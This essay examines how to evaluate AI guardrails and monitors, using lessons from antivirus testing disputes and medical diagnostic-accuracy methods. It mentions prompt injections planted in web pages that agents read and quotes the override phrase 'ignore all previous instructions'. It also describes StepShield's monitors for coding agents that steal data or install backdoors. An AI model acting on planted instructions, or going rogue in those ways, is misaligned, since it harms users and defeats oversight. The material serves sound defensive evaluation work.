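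These limits apply only to classifiers that detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A guardrail that also covers hate speech, fraud and prompt injection would find more attacks and probably raise more false alarms. The figures come from the company that built the classifiers, but they still show that a false positive rate far below 1% is possible on real traffic. They also support the caution about hard test items. When choosing thresholds for the early version, the researchers allowed up to 5% additional false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

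The base rate of attacks on a public chatbot is a poor guide to the rate in other uses. Anyone can attack a public chatbot, and some people do for fun. Employees using an internal tool have less reason to attack it and are easier to identify, so direct attacks are presumably rarer. But the tool may also read emails and documents from outsiders, which can contain hidden instructions.

For an agent that browses the web, the base rate is the share of pages it reads that contain an attack. In 2026, Google researchers searched an archive of web pages for known prompt-injection patterns, then used a language model and human reviewers to remove false positives. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining results included some malicious attacks, but also pranks, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI agents and attempts to keep them away. The base rate therefore depends partly on whether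 a tester counts a prank as an attack.

A scan of the web also samples different pages from the ones an agent reads. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's archive covers 2 to 3 billion pages a month, but the study focused on static sites and left out social media. A search for known patterns will also miss new ones. An agent doesn't visit pages at random. It may read one popular forum thousands of times, and an attacker needs only one comment there. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and outside attackers can all plant instructions in web pages.

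Base rates can also change suddenly, because one person with a script can send thousands of attacks. For these reasons, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of base rates. A buyer who thinks the rate lies between one in 100 and one in 10,000 can use both rows of the table above to check whether the product would be acceptable at each rate.

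### Is an 8.1% rate of rogue behaviour realistic?

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) calculates a figure that most evaluations omit, the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) at a stated base rate. It tests monitors that watch coding agents for rogue behaviour, meaning actions outside the agent's task that cause or risk harm. The best of the four types compared, a language model that judges each step, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones. If 8.1% of runs were rogue, a base rate the paper calls "realistic", 60% of that monitor's alarms would be correct.

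The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in Felicia and colleagues' test set, 639 out of 7,935. They defend it as conservative because other sources report higher failure rates, including 23.9% in the ToolEmu benchmark and 62.5% to 82.2% in AgentHarm. But researchers built those benchmarks to expose dangerous behaviour. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, so its results measure how often an agent goes along with a harmful request, not how often anyone makes one. Felicia and colleagues also cite an industry figure of one failure in three, but an agent that fails at a task hasn't necessarily gone rogue.

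Their reason for using artificial runs also counts against 8.1% as the real rate of rogue events. They generated the runs partly because genuine rogue events are "too rare for statistical evaluation", but at 8.1%, a log of 10,000 runs would contain 810 of them, more than their test set has.

The false positive rate is also uncertain. The 5.6% comes from only six errors in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 2.6% and 11.6%. That range alone would put the share of correct alarms between 42% and 76%. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the same judge caught 62% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean ones. The paper describes the clean runs in that set as artificially hard for the judge and favors the smaller set, which shares no material with the development data. That preference is reasonable, but nobody knows which set is closer to a real company's logs.

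| Share of runs that are rogue | Alarms that are right, using the smaller set's rates | Using the larger set's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 13% |
| 1% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A rate of 8.1% might be right for a deliberate security exercise, or if "rogue" included minor oversteps such as opening an unrelated file. It looks much too high for the behaviour StepShield tests, such as stealing data and installing hidden backdoors. At that rate, agents would do such things in about one run out of 12, and a company with that problem should probably switch them off before choosing a monitor.

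### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

A vendor might reply that the share of correct alarms doesn't matter much if a wrong block costs a few seconds and a missed attack could ruin the company. To test this, let *M* be the cost of a missed attack and *B* the cost of a wrong block. Then:

expected cost per request = *r*·(1 − *s*)·*M* + (1 − *r*)·*f·B*

Without a guardrail, the expected cost is *r·M*. Leaving aside its price, the guardrail is worth having if:

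*M* ÷ *B* > (1 − *r*)·*f* ÷ (*r·s*)

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per true alarm. At one attack per 1,000 requests, a guardrail with DKnownAI Guard's measured rates is worth using only if a missed attack costs more than 99 times as much as a wrong block. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, the two costs would only need to be about equal. So the vendor is right that a guardrail whose alarms are 99% false can still be a good purchase.

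The same formula can choose between thresholds. Take the detector from the earlier threshold example, which caught 97% of attacks with 20% false positives at the low threshold, 90% with 5% at the middle one and 70% with 0.5% at the high one. Suppose a wrong block costs $1 and one in 1,000 requests is an attack. The expected costs per million requests are:

| Cost of a missed attack | No guardrail | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
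|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5,000 | $6,500 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $100 | $100,000 | $35,000 | $60,000 | $203,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $305,000 | $150,000 | $230,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000,000 | $3,005,000 | $1,050,000 | $500,000 |

The cheapest choice is no guardrail when a missed attack costs $5, the high threshold when it costs $100, the middle one at $1,000 and the low one at $10,000. The middle threshold becomes cheaper than the high one once a missed attack costs about $225. If one request in 100 were an attack, that figure would be about $22. A tenfold error in the base rate therefore distorts the choice about as much as a tenfold error in the cost of a missed attack, so a buyer can't ignore the base rate just because attacks are expensive.

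A guardrail should block a request if the probability that it is an attack is above *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*), where *B* is the harm from a wrong block and *M* is the harm from a missed attack. The guardrail's score may not match that probability in real traffic, even if it did in the vendor's test. Suppose half the test items were attacks and 99% of the items scoring 0.99 really were attacks. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 requests, only about 9% of requests with that score would be attacks. Blocking them would still make sense if a missed attack did more than about ten times as much harm as a wrong block.

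How much a false alarm matters depends on what the guardrail does next. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a small classifier screens everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, so a high false alarm rate there is acceptable. The first stage also makes the second stage's task easier, because attacks are less rare in the traffic it passes on. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the first stage passes on nearly all the attacks, about one in 100 of the requests reaching the second stage is an attack.

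Other false alarms block legitimate requests or take up staff time. *PIDS-Bench* points out that a block in front of the model is final because the request never reaches the model. If staff spend one minute on each alarm, reviewing the nearly 97,000 alarms in the first example would take about 1,600 hours per million requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reviews would take 33 hours.

Tired reviewers can also cancel out the benefit of a low threshold. If they have learned to expect false alarms and act on only 60% of the true ones, a 96.5% catch rate becomes 58%. In the formula, *s* and *f* are separate numbers, but a higher *f* can lower the effective *s* when people have to act on the alarms.

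Companies have options between blocking everything and ignoring the alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that set a waiting time before a company acts on a signal. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker who attacks with every message, and a guardrail has DKnownAI Guard's measured rates. A user who sets off one alarm has a 1% chance of being an attacker. After three alarms on three messages, the chance is about 50% if false alarms are independent. Often they aren't. For example, a lawyer who pastes in contracts may set off the same false alarm all day. Waiting also lets the first attacks through, so it suits decisions about suspending accounts better than decisions about payments.

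For payments and other high-stakes actions, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only at the point of decision. False alarms can be easier to justify for a phone call before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. Attacks also probably make up a larger share of large-transfer requests than of all requests, so a larger share of the alarms will be right.

Laboratories limit false alarms even when an attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction, yet Cunningham and colleagues say that the early version's 0.38% refusal rate and computing costs limited its practical use. In the example above, a low threshold blocks about 200,000 harmless requests per million and still misses 30 of the 1,000 attacks. A company that couldn't survive one of those 30 has to restrict what the AI system can do, so that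 a missed attack can't cause a catastrophe.

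## What did antivirus testing learn about vendors' claims?

Antivirus companies advertised detection rates long before anyone sold AI guardrails, and outside laboratories have tested their products for decades. Some vendors tuned their products to the tests, supplied the test files themselves or used contracts to prevent testing, and the testers also made serious mistakes.

### Artificial traffic in the DARPA tests

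Some of the problems appeared early in a neighbouring field, the detection of break-ins to computer networks. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared detectors that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid researchers to develop. The laboratory needed traffic in which it knew every attack, but nobody can know the intention behind every connection on a real network (KDnuggets, 2007). Lincoln therefore built a closed network, generated artificial traffic resembling that of a US Air Force base, and inserted the attacks by hand, so that its labels didn't depend on any detector's output.

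But a detector's false positive rate depends on the harmless traffic, and in this test the harmless traffic was artificial. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called the evaluation "significant and monumental" but argued that some of its methods may have biased the results. He also complained that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated their data, so readers couldn't tell whether the artificial traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry odd but harmless traffic, such as the output of a badly configured printer. If the artificial traffic didn't include it, detectors would raise fewer false alarms in the test than in use.

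There was no easy alternative. McHugh noted in later slides for the Software Engineering Institute that real data is difficult to label and artificial data has other problems. The Lincoln data stayed in use despite the criticism. The organisers of KDD Cup '99, a data-mining contest, built their dataset from the 1998 traffic, and in 2003 the Lincoln data was still the largest public benchmark of its kind.

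A guardrail vendor that has a language model write the harmless messages for its test faces the same difficulty.

### Products tuned to the test

On 30 April 2015, three antivirus laboratories accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a different product from the one its customers used. The laboratories were AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in the UK.

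Qihoo's software could run several detection engines. According to the laboratories' statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every version Qihoo submitted had Qihoo's own engine switched off and one from another company, Bitdefender, switched on. As far as the laboratories could tell, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Some of the test versions came from apparently public parts of Qihoo's website, so downloading the product from there wouldn't have ensured that a tester got the version customers used.

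The laboratories withdrew all the awards they had given Qihoo that year. Shortly before, Qihoo had tied with Bitdefender and Kaspersky for first place in an AV-TEST round, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

Customers could switch on the Bitdefender engine, but most people never change their settings, which is why most tests use the defaults. The choice of engine can greatly affect protection. For October 2017, AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* lists a protection score of 1 out of 6 for the default engine and 4 for the same version with engines from Bitdefender and another company, Avira. However, it also lists a score of 5.5 in December 2014 for a product labelled with Qihoo's own engine, so the gap may have been much smaller at the time of the scandal.

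Qihoo said that many popular Chinese add-ons count as malware under Western definitions but do nothing malicious, and that all Chinese vendors adjust their products for foreign laboratories. Its point about definitions is reasonable, because a test can be unfair to a product built for another market. But Qihoo could have made that argument openly and asked for separate results. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that it instead denied supplying a different version and left the three laboratories' tests. By August, AV-TEST was listing new Qihoo results again.

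The next case came within days. AV-TEST noticed that software from another Chinese company, Tencent, had become much faster from one month to the next. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, explained that Tencent's scanner was skipping AV-TEST's speed-test programs, which it recognised by their file names. When the laboratory renamed them, the product slowed down significantly.

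The list of exempt programs also changed whenever the laboratory changed its test. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said it was hard to keep anything secret because each user's copy sent data back to Tencent. The exemptions made customers less safe, since an attacker could have hidden malware by giving it the name of an exempt program. The three laboratories also withdrew Tencent's 2015 awards.

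Unlike Qihoo, Tencent gave testers and customers the same software. All its recent public versions contained the exemptions, so comparing the test copy with the public one would not have revealed them. AV-TEST investigated after noticing a sudden jump in speed, and confirmed the cause by changing file names, which should have made no difference.

Both kinds of tuning would be easier with a hosted guardrail, which runs on the vendor's own servers. The vendor can see which account sends each request, so it could give a laboratory's account different settings or a different model. It also receives all the test prompts and could train on them before the next round. Testers can make this harder by buying an ordinary account under another name and writing new prompts each time. They can also copy AV-TEST's approach by changing the names, formatting and order of the test items to see whether the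 results change.

### Test files from the seller

Cylance, an American company that sold antivirus software based on machine learning, urged customers to test products themselves and ignore reports paid for by marketing departments. It also offered them malware to use in those tests.

In April 2017, the news site Ars Technica reported that an engineer evaluating Cylance's product in November 2016 had tested it on 48 files supplied by the company. According to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, Cylance's product flagged all 48, while competing products flagged fewer. But the engineer became suspicious of nine files, and checks by the engineer, Ars Technica and other researchers found malware in only two of them.

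If the other 39 files were genuine malware, a perfect product would have flagged 41 files and passed the seven harmless ones. Because Cylance's labels counted all 48 files as malware, that product would have scored only 85%, against 100% for Cylance. SecurityWeek puts Cylance's false positive rate at just over 14.5%, which is seven out of all 48 files, but Cylance flagged all seven of the harmless files, a rate of 100%. Seven damaged files are weak evidence of how Cylance would treat ordinary software, but the test would have counted each false alarm as a success.

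Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) explains how the company made the files. Cylance downloaded files that at least ten antivirus products had flagged, then ran them through packing software, which changes a file's digital fingerprint, so that rivals couldn't recognise them from a list of known malware. Packing a file that was already packed sometimes broke it. Cylance says that it distributed the broken files by accident and had fixed the process months earlier, and that anyone who ran them on an unprotected machine would have noticed they were broken.

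An accident is plausible, but it could still have favoured Cylance. Its product estimated from a file's contents how likely the file was to be malicious, so it may well have kept flagging files that looked like packed malware but no longer worked. A product that judged programs by their behaviour would have had nothing to detect.

Cylance had a good reason to alter the files. The researcher David Harley told SecurityWeek that malware most vendors already know is of little use for comparing products, because most will catch it. But whoever alters a sample has to check that it still works. According to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*, one of the first two documents from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) had already required testers to verify that samples were correctly classified as malicious. That rule didn't apply to a vendor giving files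 to a customer.

Guardrail testers can make the same mistake when they have a language model reword known attacks. Some of the new versions will no longer work on any model, but they keep the label "attack". A guardrail that reacts to suspicious vocabulary will get credit for flagging them.

Other comparisons of Cylance with its rivals gave very different results:

| Test | Conditions | Cylance | Rival |
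|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, February 2016 | Online, default installation | 92% | Kaspersky 98% |
| MRG Effitas, June 2016 | Malware only minutes old | 91% | Sophos 97% |
| AV-TEST, described by Cylance in 2017 | Offline, products a week out of date | Over 97% | Next best 67% |

The first row comes from AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Product Comparative Real-World Protection Test* (2016), which the two laboratories paid for themselves. The second comes from Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016). Sophos requested that test and beat Cylance in it, which would normally be a reason for doubt. However, Sophos' payment doesn't seem to have lowered Cylance's score much, since its 91% is close to the 92% it scored in the laboratories' own test. Sophos might still not have published a comparison that it lost.

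Cylance's *Real World AV Testing with Integrity* (2017) describes the third test. AV-TEST froze the products for seven days, disconnected them from the internet, and then ran 100 new malware samples. This cut off the updates and online lookups that many rivals relied on. The result is relevant to an isolated factory computer, but much less to an office laptop that is nearly always online. Cylance scored above 90% in all three tests, so the conditions mostly affected its competitors' scores.

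Even the self-funded test needs careful reading. Its summary says Cylance "protected" in 63% of exploit attacks, which take advantage of flaws in other software, but the detailed results show that Cylance stopped 29 of 40, or 72.5%. The 63% is a score based on five points for stopping an attack early and four for stopping it later. Kaspersky stopped 39 of the 40 and scored 94%, so it was clearly better by either measure. But a reader who took 63% for a catch rate would have thought Cylance missed 15 attacks instead of 11.

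### Contracts that keep testers out

AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas tried to buy a licence for Cylance's product through two IT companies, one in Italy and one in Austria, but neither company got one. A third party eventually gave the laboratories access. They suspected that newer vendors were avoiding tests to keep making unproven claims.

A customer who owned the product might not have been free to publish test results. An undated Cylance licence agreement forbids customers to disclose the results of "any benchmark tests or other tests" without the company's written consent. If a vendor can block publication, the published results will tend to be favourable, even if all of them are accurate.

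Cylance and Sophos also accused each other of rigging demonstrations. Sophos said Cylance had switched off default protections in Sophos's product at a public event, and that Sophos won when a customer insisted on the proper settings. Sophos then published a video of its own comparison, but later withdrew it and said Cylance had threatened the reseller that supplied the software. Cylance (2016), without naming its competitor, said someone had disabled memory protection and script control in its product for a misleading video. It also accused vendors of removing samples that their own products missed. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about either demonstration, but both companies were arguing that whoever configures a rival's product can decide the result.

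NSS Labs, an American testing company, fought a similar dispute in court. It tested products privately for vendors and also published comparisons. In 2016, it agreed to test Falcon, a product from the security company CrowdStrike, in private. CrowdStrike was unhappy with NSS's testing, and while the two were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also include Falcon in a public test. CrowdStrike refused to take part. NSS got the software through another company, although CrowdStrike's standard terms banned access by third parties and "any competitive analysis".

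CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in February 2017, days before NSS was due to present its test results at a conference. The US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report (*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*). The judge found a strong public interest in information about products, and said that CrowdStrike could rebut any mistakes publicly. He also thought that NSS's business would be at risk if vendors could stop publication whenever they questioned its methods. NSS published the report and gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a "caution" rating.

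Two years later, NSS retracted the result and apologised to CrowdStrike. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes NSS's statement that the testing was "incomplete" and that it hadn't properly configured the product with its prevention features enabled. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't know how much the evidence persuaded NSS and how much it just wanted to end the lawsuit. CrowdStrike may also have contributed to the gaps in the test, since it told SecurityWeek in 2017 that it had suspended the account as soon as it learned NSS was using it.

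The judge was right that vendors shouldn't be able to veto results, but public rebuttal worked badly for buyers. Anyone choosing a product in 2017 had NSS's rating and CrowdStrike's objection to it, but no good way to decide between them.

### AMTSO's rules and the objection to them

AMTSO began in 2008, and both vendors and testers can join. In May 2017, as Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* reports, it said that recent controversies had highlighted the need for objective standards. Its members approved a draft that month and a first full version, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018), a year later. The standard has five main elements:

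- Advance notice: the tester tells vendors before the test starts that it will include their products.
- A published test plan: the tester sets out the method, the participants and the schedule.
- Equal treatment: the tester applies the same conditions to every product.
- Disclosed funding: readers can find out who paid for the test.
- A dispute period: vendors can challenge individual results.

Testers still use the standard. Virus Bulletin (2024) published a plan for VB100, its certification test, under version 1.3, and AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) refers to the same version.

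A test can follow the standard without being difficult or realistic, because the standard doesn't prescribe a testing method. VB100, for example, checks whether one layer of a product can detect common Windows malware without too many false alarms. A buyer can conclude from a pass that this layer meets a minimum, but not which of two certified products is better.

Dispute periods also require work from both the vendors and the laboratory. In the AV-Comparatives malware test with 38 disputes, only nine of the 21 vendors sent any feedback. The laboratory says vendors sometimes insist that a plainly malicious file is clean, so someone other than the vendor must make the final decision.

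NSS Labs refused to follow the standard and in September 2018 sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under antitrust law. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who didn't comply. It also argued that advance notice defeats the purpose of independent testing because it lets vendors prepare their products for the specific threats in a test.

The US Department of Justice took no position on whether the standard was fair, but it questioned AMTSO's claim to a legal exemption for standards bodies, which depends on a balance of interests. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) pointed out that a rule requiring 70% of votes offers no protection if one group has overwhelming voting power. According to the National Law Review, AMTSO had three times as many vendors as testers. If each member had one vote, vendors would have had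 75% of the votes and could have met the 70% threshold without any tester's support.

AMTSO replied that anyone could join, that its membership reflected a market with more vendors than testers, and that the standard was voluntary. In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (2019), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS to amend it. The judge found no facts suggesting that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy, and noted that ESET had voted against the standard. SearchSecurity reports that NSS also failed to show how the alleged conspiracy had harmed the market.

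The ruling didn't settle whether AMTSO was balanced. *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, says the court declined to rule on the exemption. NSS Labs dropped the case in December 2019 (NSS Labs, 2019) and closed in October 2020, citing the effects of the pandemic.

AMTSO's reply about its membership is weak. If a market has many vendors and few testers, that is a reason to give testers extra votes or a veto, since the rules exist to check what vendors sell. A better defence is that the standard is voluntary, but a small laboratory that depends on vendors for income might not feel free to ignore it. According to NSS's complaint, Symantec announced in May 2018 that it would refuse to deal with testing companies that didn't follow the standard. Still, ESET's vote shows that vendors didn't all want the same thing, and the five elements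 are sensible regardless of who wrote them.

The objection to advance notice is harder to answer because there is evidence on both sides. The Falcon test suggests what can go wrong when a tester configures a product without the vendor's help, and Tencent's exemptions show what a vendor can do when it knows how a test works. A tester can reduce both risks by telling vendors the method and asking for their recommended settings, while keeping the test items secret until the test is over. The vendor can then correct a bad configuration and prepare for the general type of attack, but not for the particular attacks in the test. Preparing for the general type helps customers if the test resembles real use.

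### Perfect scores in MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit, has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2019. It imitates the techniques of known attackers and publishes what each participating product detected. It doesn't rank the products, so each vendor can summarise the data as it likes.

Several vendors summarised their results in MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations as 100% detection. Palo Alto Networks says that its product detected every technique in two successive rounds without delays or configuration changes. Viscusi, in *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, reports that SentinelOne's product detected all 80 simulated attacks in 2024. If those were 80 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 3.7%. The true bound is higher because MITRE groups its simulated attacks into a few scenarios, so they are not independent.

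An analyst at the research company Forrester told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only part of its results, using settings that no real customer would use, or treating a learning exercise as a competition. Palo Alto's claim about configuration changes partly addresses the concern about settings, but a product that keeps the same settings throughout a test may still have started with ones that would flood an ordinary customer with alarms.

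Participation in MITRE's evaluations has since fallen sharply, from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed in September that they were leaving too. The companies said they wanted to use their staff and money elsewhere. Forrester also argues in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* that vendors prioritized their own products.

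That explanation is believable, because taking part requires a lot of engineering work. But the incentives had also changed, since a vendor that has already advertised 100% can't improve on it and would be embarrassed by a lower score the next year. Whatever the reason, buyers lost a way to compare three large vendors under the same conditions. A voluntary test can measure only the products whose makers agree to take part, so a tester needs enough money and legal access to buy the others.

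### Which problems the rules solved

AMTSO's standard mainly tells testers how to behave, but vendors caused many of the problems in these cases:

| Problem | Response | What the response leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo's different settings for testers | Laboratories withdrew its awards | Vendors may still recognise a tester |
| Tencent's exemptions for test programs | AV-TEST renamed the programs; laboratories withdrew awards | Advance notice may help vendors prepare |
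| Cylance's broken files | AMTSO already told testers to validate samples | Vendors can still give bad files to customers |
| NSS Labs' faulty Falcon test | Advance notice and a dispute period | Vendors can still refuse access |
| Tests paid for by one vendor | Disclosed funding | The vendor may not publish a bad result |
| Perfect scores from MITRE's data | No rule in the standard | Vendors choose which results to advertise |

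Withdrawing awards from Qihoo and Tencent was effective because customers valued the awards and three laboratories acted together. Guardrail testers have no award that customers value as much, so a vendor caught cheating would have less to lose.

### What differs for guardrails

AMTSO drafted guidance for agentic products in 2026, but testers can't simply copy the antivirus rules. The biggest difference is the reference standard. An antivirus tester can run a suspicious file on an unprotected computer and watch what happens. This method is imperfect because some malware won't run when it detects a test machine and some programs are merely risky, but it settles many disputes, including the one about Cylance's broken files.

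A prompt's effect depends on the system that receives it. The same hidden instruction may take over one email assistant, fail against another and be harmless in a chatbot without tools. A tester can therefore show that an attack works against a particular system, but not that the text is malicious everywhere. If a guardrail vendor disputes a test item, the tester needs to say which model, instructions and tools it used, and what the attack achieved.

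AI systems also vary more between runs. In their 2016 exploit test, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas recorded each attack, checked that it infected an unprotected machine, and replayed the same traffic to the two products they were comparing. A guardrail tester can send every product the same prompt, but the agent behind the guardrail may follow a malicious instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

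One successful run of an attack without the guardrail isn't enough to test whether the guardrail stops it. Suppose an attack normally succeeds in 10% of runs, and a tester sees no successes in ten runs with the guardrail on. A guardrail that did nothing would produce that result 35% of the time. If the attack normally succeeded in 40% of runs, a useless guardrail would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. The tester therefore has to run each attack many times without the guardrail first, and give more weight to attacks that usually work.

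Variation between runs also complicates disputes, because a vendor that repeats a failed test may get a different result even if the tester made no mistake. The tester should keep a complete record of each run, including the guardrail's verdict and the agent's actions, so that both sides can examine the original failure. The tester should also set the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, a vendor could ask for repeats only when its product failed, which would raise its score in the same way as rechecking only the labels that count against it.

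## How does medicine check a diagnostic test that its maker has evaluated?

A blood test for cancer and a guardrail both measure something loosely connected with what the user wants to know, compare it with a threshold, and sort the case into one of two groups. Both can miss real cases and raise false alarms. The first accuracy figures for either one often come from the company that makes it. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how far such figures overstate performance, and most of their checks work for guardrails with little change.

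### Easy cases and hard cases

In 1978, the American physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests began with excellent results and later proved to be of little use. One example was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for bowel cancer. They concluded that researchers had often tried new tests on too narrow a range of people. Advanced cancer is easier to detect than early cancer, and healthy volunteers produce fewer false positives than patients with some other illness. A study that compares very sick people with very healthy ones therefore overstates the catch rate and understates the false positive rate, an error known as spectrum bias.

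Suppose a guardrail catches 98% of crude attacks ("ignore all previous instructions") and 60% of subtle ones. If nine in ten test attacks are crude, its measured catch rate is 94%. If only three in ten attacks on a customer are crude, it catches 71% overall. The catch rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks, though not on how common attacks are.

*A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease* found that tests for this parasitic infection caught 96% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of uninfected samples in studies that used samples from blood banks. In field studies, they caught 88% and wrongly flagged 4%. Chance could explain both differences, but both are in the direction that spectrum bias would produce.

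### How much weak design inflates accuracy

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured the effect of several design flaws across 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. They compared evaluations that had a given flaw with evaluations of the same test that didn't.

Their yardstick was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the catch rate *s* and the false positive rate *f* in one number:

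diagnostic odds ratio = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)]

A guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless items has odds of 9 to 1 of flagging an attack and 1 to 19 of flagging a harmless item. Dividing the first odds by the second gives its diagnostic odds ratio, 9 × 19 = 171. The *relative* diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio in flawed studies divided by the ratio in sound ones. If a flaw has a relative ratio of 3, a sound study of this guardrail would have given 57 instead of 171, which means a catch rate of 75% with false positives still at 5%.

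The last column below does the same sum for each flaw that Lijmer and colleagues reported.

| Flaw in the study | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | What a published 90% catch rate would shrink to |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people and a separate healthy group, instead of ordinary patients | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 75% |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 80% |
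| No description of the criteria for the test | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | 84% |
| No description of the people tested | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | 87% |
| Person applying the reference standard knew the test's result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 87% |

Guardrail testers often introduce the flaw with the largest effect by taking attacks from one collection and harmless text from another. The second flaw would arise if a vendor had people check every item its product flagged but used a language model to label the rest. This is a form of what medical researchers call verification bias.

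The third and fourth flaws are only omissions from the write-up, and leaving out a description can't make a test more accurate. The likely explanation is that researchers who describe their work badly also tend to do it badly, or that they leave out what would look bad. A buyer therefore has reason to think that a data sheet with no test description is probably too optimistic as well as incomplete.

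A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 other studies. Comparing severe cases with healthy people again had the largest effect, a relative ratio of 4.9, but only five studies did this and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The ratio was 1.5 for studies that didn't take every eligible patient in turn and 1.6 for those that relied on data collected earlier. The effect of some flaws, including the use of severe cases and healthy people, varied a lot from one medical test to another, so a buyer can't correct a vendor's figure by dividing its odds by three. The two analyses do show which flaws to look for and roughly how much they can matter.

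The odds ratio can also stay almost unchanged when a bias pushes the two error rates in opposite directions, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out. If such a bias raised the guardrail's catch rate from 90% to 96.4% and its false positive rate from 5% to 13.6%, the ratio would still be about 171.

### Four sets of questions from QUADAS-2

Reviewers who combine many diagnostic studies need a consistent way to judge each one. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011), in *QUADAS-2*, divided the task into four domains. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in all four. In the first three, they also rate applicability, meaning how well the study fits the question they want to answer. Each domain translates easily into questions about a guardrail test:

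| Domain | What to ask about a guardrail test |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the tester take items at random, or in sequence, from traffic like the buyer's? Did it leave out difficult ones? |
| Index test (the product under evaluation) | Did the tester fix the threshold and settings before seeing any results? |
| Reference standard | Is the labelling procedure likely to be right, and did the labellers work without seeing the product's verdicts? |
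| Flow and timing | Did every item go through the same labelling procedure, and does every item appear in the results? Did the product change during the test? |

Li and colleagues' comparison of four guardrails does badly on patient selection because it included no ordinary traffic. For the index test, the paper reports each product's blocking rule but not whether the team chose the rules before seeing the results. The reference standard is also uncertain because the company relabelled some of the items. Flow and timing is the strongest domain because every product received every item and the published counts include them all.

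An evaluation can have little bias but poor applicability. A tester might draw English customer-service messages at random, label them carefully and fix the threshold in advance. The result would have little bias, but it would be a poor guide for a Dutch hospital whose staff paste in medical records.

In February 2026, the University of Bristol announced QUADAS-3, the successor to QUADAS-2, with the domains renamed participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers start by describing the ideal trial for their question, then judge how far the real study falls short of it. They also rate each accuracy figure separately, instead of giving the whole study one rating as they did with QUADAS-2. This suits guardrail reports, which often mix strong and weak figures. For example, reviewers would rate NeuralTrust's overall catch rate for indirect injections separately from its much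 lower rate for pages that a browsing agent reads.

### What researchers have to disclose

A reviewer can apply QUADAS only if the study describes its methods. STARD, the reporting standard for diagnostic studies, lists what a study should describe, and its general version dates from 2015. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for AI products, after a process that involved more than 240 people.

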